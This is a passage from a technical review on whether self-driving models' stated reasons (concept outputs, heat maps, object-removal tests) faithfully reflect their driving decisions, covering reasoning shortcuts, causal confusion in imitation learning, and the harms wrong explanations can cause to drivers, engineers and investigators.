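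The unresolved question about the names also matters here. Under Xu and colleagues' names, the permitting reasons are rare only on the left, so we would expect trouble only there, which is what Marconato and colleagues found in 2023. Under the more plausible names, they are rare on both sides, so the difference between left and right could come from rules that use the wrong columns of labels. In that case, some of the reason scores for turns mean very little.

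A low concept score on BDD-OIA can come from a shortcut, from a mismatch between the concepts and the labels, or from both. This is an inference from how the labels work, because the 2023 experiment did not separate the causes. The table shows how similar these causes can look in the data, since the annotators marked only the red light in all three scenes.

| Scene | Model's reasons | Error in the score | What went wrong |
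|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, empty crossing | person | one false reason, one missing | The model took the light for a person |
| Red light, people crossing | red light, person | one false reason | Nothing, if "person" means that people are in the way |
| Red light, people crossing | person | one false reason, one missing | The model missed the light, or took it for a person where there happened to be people |

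The removal of shortcuts may not explain the whole gain from reason labels, from 0.394 to 0.605, even though both versions were tested on the same labels. A network trained on reason labels also learns the annotators' habits. If they leave out people at red lights, it can learn to do the same, and its score will rise even if it gets no better at telling people from lights.

SDD-OIA gives better evidence that shortcuts can arise even when the labels are clear. Its labels record what the program put into the scene, yet DeepProbLog had a concept score of only 0.49 and a collapse of 0.86. Some of this may be because small objects are hard to recognize, but that alone would not explain why DeepProbLog predicted actions so much better than concepts.

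For BDD-OIA, researchers could tell the two explanations apart by labelling a few hundred test images for both whether each concept is present and whether it is a cause of the action, then scoring the same model against each set of labels. A model that mistook red lights for people would score poorly on both sets, while one that detected people correctly but didn't follow the annotators' habits would score well on presence.

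## How can one test whether the stated reason affected the model's decision?

Better labels could show whether a model's stated reasons are correct, but not whether those reasons affected its decision. A network can match the annotators in every scene by naming every red light correctly, yet stop because of the brake lights of the car ahead.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) contrasts faithful explanations with explanations that only seem plausible to a human reader. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, one has to run the model again after changing either the scene or, if the model computes its action from the stated reason, the reason itself.

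### Changing a concept

An engineer can easily test the reason "obstacle: person" in a concept bottleneck model. She runs the model on an image, records the concept scores and the action, then sets the person score to 0 and recomputes the action with the other scores unchanged. In the simplified predictor from earlier, $s = 4\,\hat{c}_{\text{red}} + 3\,\hat{c}_{\text{person}} - 2\,\hat{c}_{\text{clear}} - 2$, scores of 0.1 for "red", 0.8 for "person" and 0.1 for "clear" give a 0.65 probability of stopping. Setting the person score to 0 lowers the probability to 0.14. The car would now go, so the decision to stop depended on the person score.

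A network that has learned a reasoning shortcut and labels red lights as pedestrians would also pass this test. To find out what the "person" variable responds to, one has to change the image.

In a side-by-side model, the test can't show what caused the action, because overwriting the person output never changes the action, whether or not the network has learned to stop for people. Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network feeds its predicted action into its reasons, so it allows only the reverse test, in which one changes the action and sees whether the reasons change too.

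Overwriting a single score can also create a combination that no real scene has. On an empty road with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of stopping is 0.04. If the engineer raises "person" to 1, the probability reaches only 0.40, because "road is clear" is still at 0.9 even though a person is now meant to be in the road. If she also lowers "clear" to 0, the probability is 0.80. Changing the person score alone would have suggested that it could not make the car stop, even though it matters a good deal in this predictor.

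### Correcting only some concepts

People also overwrite concepts to correct a model's mistakes, but an accurate correction can make the action worse. Suppose the light is red and the crossing is empty, but the encoder has mistaken the light for a person. "Road is clear", a reason for driving on, therefore has a score of 0. Raising that score to match the empty crossing could make the model drive through the red light.

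| Corrected concepts | Red light | Person | $s$ | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Person | 0.1 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Red light | 1 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Before any correction, the two mistakes cancel out and the car stops. If a supervisor notices only that the crossing is empty and so corrects only "person", the car drives through a red light.

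Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often such corrections do harm. They used models that have unnamed variables alongside the concepts. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average error after correcting the concepts in $S$ and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the average error with no corrections. A positive value means that the true values made the predictions worse.

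Verghese and colleagues used synthetic data with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 relevant concepts that the model had no labels for. They tried all 120 possible orders for correcting the five known concepts. In models without special training, 84% of these orders were harmful. Harm was more common when the outcome depended more on the unlabelled concepts.

Verghese and colleagues then tested models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 80 different lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. They trained one group of models for benign leakage, using a method from Espinosa Zarlenga, who is also an author of the new paper. This method rewards correct predictions after all the concepts have been corrected. In these models, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders included a point at which the error was higher than with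 no correction. When they added a penalty for each correction that raises the error, that share fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

At the worst point of an order, the loss had risen by only 0.0054 on average, and by 0.0004 with the new penalty. These averages cover many images, so they can stay low while a few images do much worse. The paper also proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage hold as closely as one likes. The experiments contain no driving data, so they don't show how often a partial correction would change a car's action.

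Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm to how the predictor learns. It trains on the encoder's scores, including the mistaken ones, along with the unnamed variables, and it can come to rely on how they vary together. Correcting one score but not the others may then produce a combination unlike any in training. This also limits the faithfulness test, because a large change in the action may be partly due to the unfamiliar combination. Changing related concepts together, as with "person" and "clear" above, makes this less likely.

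### Removing an object

Changing the scene works for any model, including one that predicts its reasons and actions side by side. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, look for the object that made a car stop by removing objects from a video one at a time. Their driving model takes three frames covering about a second and outputs a score for "go" and a score for "stop". Other networks detect the vehicles and people and follow them from frame to frame. When the model predicts "stop", the procedure is as follows:

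1. Choose an object $k$ and mask its pixels in every frame.
2. Delete the object's features from the model's list of objects.
3. Run the model again and record the new score for "go", $s_k^{\text{go}}$.
4. Repeat this for every object and select the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_k s_k^{\text{go}}$.

The model fills in the masked area using partial convolutions, layers that compute their output only from the pixels outside the mask. During training, Li and colleagues also deleted a random object from scenes where the driver kept going. They left the label as "go", assuming the driver would have kept going without the object. They could not do the same for stops. They point out that a driver waiting behind a car at a red light would not necessarily go if the car were deleted.

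They tested the method on the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, 104 hours of ordinary driving in which annotators marked what the driver stopped or swerved for. A choice counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the annotated box meets a set threshold. The scores below are percentages, averaged over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| How the object was chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
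|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted human gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Model's attention to each object | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention to pixels, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Object removal did best in all four situations, although its lead for crossing vehicles was only 1.1 points. Some of its success comes from training with removed objects. Without that training, its score for pedestrians was 18.9.

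These scores compare the object that mattered most to the model with the object that annotators thought had mattered to a human driver. They don't measure faithfulness, though the procedure can be used to test it. If the driver stopped for a pedestrian but the model stopped for a parked van, a perfect removal test would identify the van and be marked wrong. The 27.0 for pedestrians could therefore come from a model that stops for the wrong things, from a test that fails to find what the model stopped for, or from badly fitting boxes. Poor fit explains only part of the low score, because even at the loosest threshold it was 35.7. There were also just 84 test frames with crossing pedestrians.

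Another weakness of the procedure as a test of explanations is that it always names an object. If the model stopped because of a red light, deleting each car in turn might raise the "go" score from 0.02 to 0.03 at most, and the procedure would still select a car. Li and colleagues assume that the cause is a vehicle or a person, and they excluded the dataset's stops for red lights and signs from the evaluation. A faithfulness test should also check whether removing the object changes the model's action. *DROID* (2021) extends this work with a redesigned model of the driver's decisions, and it also searches for objects that influence the driver.

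Edited images can also mislead. In one scene, a group of people was crossing, and masking any one of them gave a high "go" score, although the others were still in the road. Li and colleagues suspected that the masking had spread to the neighbouring people, because deeper layers of the model combine information from larger areas of the image. When they instead painted each person out of the picture and ran the same model without the special masking, the scores were lower, as they should be. The original scores had therefore reflected the masking as well as the person's removal. Simpler edits are no safer, because a black rectangle in place of a pedestrian is an object that probably never appeared on a road in the model's training images.

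*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tests systems that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. It alters the written reasoning to see whether the path changes. It also removes the object that the reasoning picked out and has the model produce both the reasoning and the path again.

The same comparison is useful for a side-by-side model trained on BDD-OIA. Suppose the model outputs "stop" and "obstacle: person", and someone then removes the people from the image. If both outputs change, both depended on the people. If the reason disappears but the car still stops, either the people had no effect on the action or something else was enough to stop the car. If the car goes but the reason remains, the action depended on the people and the reason came from something else, perhaps the painted crossing.

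### When two causes hide each other

At the intersection with a red light and people crossing, either cause is enough reason to stop, so changing only one may leave the action the same, even in a model that uses both. The test should therefore change them together as well as separately. The table shows how four imaginary models would respond to four versions of the image.

| What the model stops for | Original | People removed | Light turned green | Both changes |
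|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red light or people | Stop | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Only a red light | Stop | Stop | Go | Go |
| Only people | Stop | Go | Stop | Go |
| Brake lights ahead | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

Only the joint change distinguishes the model that takes both causes into account from the one that follows brake lights. The single changes are still needed, since the first three models all respond to the joint change in the same way.

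The simplified predictor behaves like the model in the first row. At this intersection, its probability of stopping is 0.98. With "person" set to 0 it is 0.80, with "red" set to 0 it is 0.55, and with both set to 0 it is 0.10. Each single change lowers the probability, so checking the probabilities as well as the final action can reveal a hidden cause. But a steeper predictor might output nearly 1 in the first three cases, and then only setting both concepts to 0 would noticeably lower the probability.

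Testing joint changes takes much more computation when a scene has many objects. Ten objects can be removed in 1,023 combinations, though only 45 are pairs. A practical search would remove single objects first, then pairs, and stop at the smallest set that changes the action. People who are crossing together can count as one object, which would also have avoided the problem with Li and colleagues' group of pedestrians. It is better to change a traffic light's colour than to delete the light, because a junction without lights has different rules and a car might be right to stop there for another reason.

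### Where heat maps fit in

Making a heat map takes less computation than removing objects one by one, because it scores every part of the image at once. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, trained a transformer to predict the four BDD-OIA actions and compared six ways of making heat maps for it. Their own method combines the network's attention weights, the size of the features those weights apply to, and gradients, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image.

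The researchers compared the maps by masking up to 20% of each image, starting with the patches each map showed as brightest, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. They filled the masked patches with the image's average colour because black patches might themselves affect the network's output. Over 1,000 test images, the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 644 for their method and 673 for raw attention weights, a difference of about 4%. None of the six methods chose patches at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if a random fifth of each image were masked.

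Zhu and colleagues warn that people prefer maps that match their expectations, even when another map reflects the network better. They also write that it is still an open question whether the highlighted pixels are faithful to the decision. Even a faithful map would give only a location, while a reason such as "obstacle: person" is a claim about what the network used there.

### Signals that accompany the action

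Removing the objects a model names won't reveal a cause that nobody thought to name. Models that learn by imitating drivers are especially prone to depend on such causes, a problem known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two models of the same design. The camera image for one includes the dashboard, where an indicator light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the dashboard is hidden in the image for the other. Both imitate the recorded driver well, but only the model without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the indicator light is on.

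A model that brakes only when the brake indicator is on can still match recorded driving almost perfectly. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds at a time, the camera takes ten frames a second, and the indicator lags one frame behind the pedal. The model will be right in 29 of the 30 braking frames, missing only the first, and will brake for one extra frame at the end. But when the model is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the indicator never comes on and the car never brakes.

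If the same model also output reasons, it could correctly output "obstacle: person" at every recorded stop for a pedestrian, because it could compute that reason from the pedestrian's pixels. Neither the action score nor the reason score would reveal a problem.

Besides the dashboard illustration, de Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Wang and colleagues compared two models of the same design in a realistic video game, one of which also received the car's recent positions.

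| | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model given the history predicted the recorded driver's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot (standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55), but the model without the history did better on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues take this as strong evidence of causal confusion. The result fits that explanation well, since a car's recent positions show what the driver was just doing, and she is usually still doing it a moment later. But the experiment doesn't isolate the signal that made the driving worse.

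Their own experiments come closer to isolating it, because they added only the previous action to the model's input in five simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this lowered the prediction error on held-out demonstrations, but the model scored fewer points when it played. As a remedy, they propose training one model that can run with any subset of its input variables, trying different subsets, and keeping the subset that performs best. This worked in several of these tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

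One can check a driving model for causal confusion by changing only the accompanying signal. If switching on the indicator in a picture of an empty road makes the car brake, the model relies on the indicator. Most BDD-OIA models receive a single frame, so they have no previous action to copy, but they could still follow the brake lights of the car ahead. Echterhoff and colleagues' text-concept model is at greater risk of this confusion because it also receives the car's recent driving history. Pairing the same images with the history from a different clip would show how much of its prediction comes from the concepts.

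### What newer work on causal confusion adds

Recent papers have found the same problem with information about the vehicle's own state. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can get competitive driving results using only the car's own motion and navigation instructions, with no view of the road. A good driving score is therefore not evidence that the model's decisions depended on the pedestrians it can describe. The paper adds that when language improves a driving model, it is unclear whether the improvement comes from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language, and that standard driving scores cannot distinguish the two.

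There are several theories about what causes the confusion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes it to designs that mix the car's own state into the representation of the scene too early, which lets the planner bypass the scene. Its design keeps the two separate until later. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute it to noise in the human driving that models imitate. A driver may drift from the middle of the lane for reasons that no camera records, and a model trained to reproduce the drift will associate it with whatever happens to be in view. They therefore replace points on the driver's path with nearby points on the lane's centre line, and train the model to avoid the predicted positions of other road users.

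Huang and colleagues' model completed 48.64% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tasks, and did much better than the same design trained by imitation alone. This is good evidence that the training method improves driving, but weaker evidence that the model now responds to the right causes, because a car that keeps to its lane and avoids collisions would score better whatever it was responding to.

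In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use a driver's gaze to indicate the causes of the driver's decisions. They recorded where people looked during 200 simulated drives and trained a network to be most active in the same parts of the image. They chose ten tasks in which causal confusion seemed most likely. Compared with plain imitation, the driving score improved by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. They acknowledge that the method doesn't address copying the previous action.

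It also assumes that people look at what causes their actions. In Li and colleagues' comparison, predicted gaze found the pedestrian responsible for a stop hardly more often than chance (8.9 compared with 7.1), although those predictions came from a model trained on another dataset and tended to centre on the far end of the road. GABRIL's activation maps highlight bicycles and oncoming cars that a person would look at, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues present as a gain in explainability. The network was trained to produce such maps, so their resemblance to human gaze doesn't show what its decision depended on.

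### Equally accurate models with different explanations

If one can't test a model directly, comparing it with equally accurate models may at least show whether its explanation is the only one possible. *Rashomon in the Streets* does this with models that predict a car's action from descriptions of where nearby objects are and how they are moving. The researchers used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes in which annotators had marked the relevant objects. They kept every model with at least 95% of the best model's performance. This left 100 models built from decision trees and 32 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together.

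They did not count how often two models blame different objects. Instead, they ranked 42 features for the tree models and 45 for the graph networks, such as how near an object is or whether it is approaching, by their influence on the output. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

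Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ the number of features, and $S$ measures how far the features' rank totals are from their average. The mean W was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. Given the number of models in each group, these values correspond to average correlations of about 0.31 and 0.04 between two models' rankings. For correct predictions alone, W rose to 0.40 and 0.14.

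The paper finds more agreement on the few most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is meant to be chance. But random choices would give similar values, because the formula treats each feature as a yes-or-no choice with even odds, when only one feature in 42 can be the top one. Two models that chose their top feature at random would still agree that nearly all the others were not on top, so kappa would be about 0.91. For a random top five, it would be about 0.58.

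Low agreement shows that accuracy on this data doesn't determine which features a model uses. It doesn't prove that any of the explanations is unfaithful, since each could be accurate for its own model. The models could also be responding to the same object. If one relies on a pedestrian being close and another on the same pedestrian approaching, they would rank their features differently while stopping for the same person. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the ranking methods.

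Agreement between models' explanations would not prove much either, because a hundred models trained on the same recordings may all learn to follow the brake lights ahead and then agree on the wrong cause. *Rashomon in the Streets* acknowledges that a scene can contain several good reasons to stop, such as a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the road, but that its data labels only one cause per action. It suggests leaving out the objects that models had found relevant and running the models again. Doing this for every model, with single objects and with pairs, would show how often equally accurate models really stop for different things.

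## What harm can a wrong reason do if the action was right?

A wrong reason harms nobody at the moment a car correctly stops, but it can lead to harm when somebody acts on it. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over if necessary, may use the reason to predict what the car will do next. An engineer may use it to decide what to repair, and an investigator to work out why a crash happened.

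A car waits at a red light while people cross in front of it. Its decision depends only on the light, but it reports "obstacle: person". A second car with the reverse fault stops only for people but reports "traffic light is red". Both cars are right to stop, and both reasons are true of the scene. The faults appear only when one of the two conditions changes. The table compares what each car does with what an observer would expect from its stated reason.

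| What changes | Stops for the light, reports a person | Stops for people, reports the light |
|---|---|---|
| The light turns green while people are still crossing | Expected to wait, but drives at the people | Expected to go, but waits |
| The people leave while the light is still red | Expected to go, but waits | Expected to wait, but runs the red light |

Each car behaves unexpectedly in one harmless case and one dangerous case. Before the dangerous case arises, the stated reason is also reassuring, because it suggests that the car responds to the thing it ignores.

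### Predicting the next move

A safety driver who believes that the car is waiting for the people ahead may be slower to brake when it pulls away. In an invented example, the people are 5 metres ahead, the car accelerates at 2 m/s², and its brakes slow it at 6 m/s². If the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, the car stops after 3.0 metres. If she brakes half a second later, it needs 5.3 metres to stop and hits the people.

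A test on a real car comes close to this situation, except that the wrong reason was the driver's own guess and the display corrected it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added a concept layer to a planner from Motional, a company that develops self-driving cars. The planner proposes several paths, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and takes the best. The researchers replaced its last layer with two new ones and left the rest unchanged. The resulting system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), chooses the path

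$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}}, \qquad \hat{i} = \arg\max_i R'\big(C(z_i)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the planner's internal description of the scene and path $i$, $C$ turns it into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist", and $R'$ computes the path's score from those concept scores alone. $C$ learned from labelled driving situations, and $R'$ learned to choose the same paths as the original planner. This makes CW-Net a concept bottleneck inside a finished planner.

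An experienced safety driver then tested the car on a closed course or private lot, with the concept scores shown on the dashboard. In three situations, the driver gave the wrong reason for a stop.

| Where the car stopped | Driver's explanation | Concept display | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone | "Close to another vehicle" was active | The car set off again after the driver had moved it away from the parked cars |
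| Beside a traffic cone | The cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" rose, with no vehicle there | The car stopped at the same place after they removed the cone |
| In front of a cyclist | The cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | A rule-based backup system had stopped the car |

The cyclist test is the most important of the three for safety. The car stopped every time, but the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Over repeated tests, the driver noticed the low reading and began switching to self-driving at lower speeds, so the car also approached more slowly. Kenny and colleagues found only afterwards that this caution was justified.

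A side-by-side model trained on annotators' reasons would probably have reported "cyclist" at every stop, because a cyclist was in the way. The driver would then have had no reason to slow down. This harm is plausible, but the test does not demonstrate it, because nobody gave the driver a false reading. The display also did not identify what had stopped the car. The backup system was outside the planner, so even a faithful explanation of the planner did not fully explain the car's behaviour.

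In the cone test, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was false about the road, where there was no vehicle, but it apparently described the planner correctly. A spurious causal attribution can instead name something that is on the road but did not cause the model's decision. The concept in the cone test was still useful for predicting the car's behaviour, because the car braked when the concept's score rose. Removing the cone showed that the cone was not needed for the stop, but did not show what the planner had mistaken for a vehicle. The pick-up zone test is weaker evidence, because moving the car changed its position relative to everything nearby, not just the parked cars.

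Kenny and colleagues also recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group received the CW-Net explanations and the other received generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference (1.58 standard deviations). This shows that people revise their beliefs when an explanation contradicts them. They might also do so when the explanation is wrong, but the study did not include wrong explanations.

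*Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes larger online studies that used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. In those studies, the explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do. Improvement in these predictions is a more direct measure of usefulness than agreement with somebody else's belief.

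### When passengers notice the mistake

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, gave people wrong explanations of correct driving. Their 232 participants watched short videos of simulated driving, each in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but its explanations differed. In the accurate version, the car might say it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In the second, it named a cyclist instead, and in the third, it also announced the wrong action, merging right.

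After each video, participants rated the car from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on it or take control themselves.

| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

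A wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by about 1.5 points, even though the driving was the same. All the differences between versions were statistically significant. The study therefore shows that wrong reasons harm people's confidence and their stated willingness to rely on the car. But participants watched videos and could not take over, so the study does not show what they would have done on the road.

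A passenger may also be right to lose confidence. If a concept bottleneck model mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it bases its driving decision on that mistake, so the passenger has grounds to worry about the driving. In a side-by-side model, the same mistake may be unrelated to how the car drives. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, to reassure passengers when only the explanation has failed, but warn that these could mislead if the two systems are connected.

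Their participants could see that the explanation was wrong because the person in the road was plainly not on a bicycle. They also saw the accurate version of the same video, so they could easily compare the two. A passenger at the red light cannot see the mistake this way when the car reports "obstacle: person" and people really are crossing. She would probably remain as confident as if the explanation were correct. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

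Kaufman and colleagues also argue that a wrong action can injure someone but a wrong justification cannot. This is true of the stop itself, but a justification can affect what people do afterwards. In the cyclist test, how fast the driver chose to approach depended on whether the driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist.

### Choosing what to repair

Suppose a car stops at a red light and reports that it stopped for a person, but nobody is on the crossing. An engineer reviewing the recording sees a correct stop and a false reason, so only the reason appears to need fixing.

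If the model computes its action and reasons side by side, she may be right. She can retrain the reason output without affecting the stop, as long as she leaves their shared features unchanged. But if the model has learned a reasoning shortcut in which its "person" variable responds to red lights, that variable stops the car. Training the "person" variable to stay off at empty crossings, without also teaching the "red light" variable to respond, could make the car run red lights. This happened in the earlier example where a supervisor corrected only "person".

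A wrong reason can also lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. In the cone test, an engineer who accepted the driver's guess might have collected more training scenes with cones, although the car stopped without a cone present. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that CW-Net's explanation helped the researchers understand and eventually resolve the problem. Tomov works for Motional and co-wrote the paper, so this is the developer's own account.

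Even a correct reading of the concepts may show engineers where to look without identifying the repair. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the low score for "close to cyclist" may mean that the training data had too few scenes with cyclists, or that the loss function was ineffective. But their separate analysis of the test found that the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists, so adding more cyclist scenes would probably have helped little.

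Engineers also have to decide whether an imprecise concept is a fault. A model that recognizes "person in the car's path" whether the person is walking or standing has generalized usefully, while one that consistently mistakes walking for standing has a fault, though perhaps a harmless one. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people distinguish between these two cases.

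The study showed 33 participants photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI classified each photograph as dangerous or not dangerous, then displayed five snippets from other photographs to represent the concept it had supposedly detected. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The examples below are for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks.

| Type of concept | What the snippets showed | Mean rating, all photographs |
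|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalization | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on tracks and elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothes, such as blue jeans | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalizations lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions, though Müller had expected generalizations to score as high as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. Participants were much stricter about a person's position relative to the tracks. They also cared about reasons when they agreed with the decision. For photographs that both they and the AI considered dangerous, the average rating was 90.8 with a precise concept and 44.3 with an irrelevant one.

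Part of this probably transfers to driving. A person's relation to the tracks resembles a pedestrian's relation to the car's path, so people may well object to a driving model that confuses someone on the pavement with someone on the crossing. The participants' failure to value generalizations is less certain to transfer, because they were novices, not engineers. Müller also suggests that adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the snippets might make the common theme easier to recognize, and BDD-OIA's reasons are already phrases.

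The study also tested only whether people notice when a concept does not match a photograph. In the red-light example, "obstacle: person" matches the scene but is wrong because it did not influence the decision, and comparing the words with the picture would not reveal that. An engineer who preferred the model with the best-matching reasons could therefore choose the car that drives at people when the light turns green.

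### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose this happens, and an investigator examines the car's records. Shortly before the crash, they show "stop" with the reason "obstacle: person", then "move forward" with the reason "traffic light is green". She could reasonably conclude that the car had stopped for the people and then lost track of them, so she would look for a brief detection failure, although the decision had never depended on the people. If she then treated the crash as a rare lapse, other cars with the same model would keep doing the same thing whenever a light turned green before the crossing had cleared.

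This danger is greater if the model learned its reasons from observers. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes BDD-OIA among the datasets whose reasons people wrote afterwards from an outside viewpoint. A model trained on such reasons learns to give the account that a bystander would find plausible. An investigator may therefore learn what was visible on the road but little about how the software chose the action.

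In *NARRATE*, 35 experienced drivers and instructors explained their own driving in 2,050 events on public roads in Brisbane, some during the drive and others afterwards while watching video clips. Even these explanations cannot show why a car's software acted. To find that out, an investigator needs the recorded sensor data and the same version of the model, so that she can rerun it on altered scenes.

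Recorded data was essential to US investigators after an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They found that the software had classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. These errors affected the car's predictions of where she would go, rather than misleading someone later as a wrong explanation would.

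Kenny and colleagues write that poor communication between self-driving systems and drivers contributed to several prominent incidents, some fatal. None of the studies discussed here traces an accident to a wrong concept explanation. Wrong explanations have been shown to reduce confidence. They could plausibly also hinder prediction, repair and investigation, but this has not yet been shown in an accident.

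### What rules and standards ask for

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires a recorder that stores certain events and their times, including when the system is switched on, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For some events the recorder must also store a reason, such as a system failure that led to a takeover request. It does not have to store a reason for each ordinary braking or steering action.

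Two technical documents focus on the argument that a system is safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a similar argument about a vehicle's AI components. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but it covers uses such as hiring and credit. The act leaves vehicles largely to separate approval rules.

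None of these four documents requires a car to state the cause of each driving action. Tomov expects that regulators could come to require tools like CW-Net as they ask for more transparency.

Wrong reasons could still weaken a safety case that uses them as evidence. A developer might cite 1,000 correct stops with the reason "obstacle: person" to argue that a car yields to pedestrians. If the light was red every time, a car that ignores pedestrians would have made the same stops. The developer would need stops in which people were the only reason to stop.

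### Is an imperfect explanation better than none?

Even so, an unreliable explanation may be better than the guesses people would otherwise make about a car's reasons. The CW-Net tests support this. On held-out driving data, the concept layer had a precision of only 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 of 0.31. Yet its readings led the researchers to correct three mistaken beliefs about a real car, one of which had hidden a serious fault. Kaufman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safer when the car told them both what it was doing and why.

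This evidence concerns concepts that often don't match the road but still influence the decision, so it doesn't show that giving a reason with no influence on the decision is better than giving no reason. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment cannot show this either, because every video had some kind of explanation.

CW-Net's named concepts may also not fully explain its decisions. Its driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's, even though its concept predictions were often wrong. Leakage into the concept scores could explain both results. The test with the cone therefore supports the explanation in that case more strongly than the network's design does.

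An experiment could test this directly with the car that stops only for the light. One group of drivers would see no reason, another would see "obstacle: person" and a third would see "traffic light is red". The researchers would then turn the light green with people still on the crossing and measure how quickly each group braked. If the group that saw "obstacle: person" braked later than the group that saw no reason, the wrong explanation would be worse than no explanation.

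The harm may depend on whether there is time to check the reason. The researchers beside the cone could treat the display as a guess and test it by removing the cone, but a safety driver whose car starts moving towards people has no time to do that.

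## Can training with few labels or better uncertainty correct the concepts?

A driver who has no time to check a stated reason needs a model that learned the right concepts before the journey, or one that indicates when its concepts may be wrong. Researchers have tried both approaches with models that apply traffic rules to learned concepts. They try to correct the concepts by adding labels, a second task or a restriction on the network, and to reveal doubtful ones by training several networks that disagree with each other.

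### What the remedies add to training

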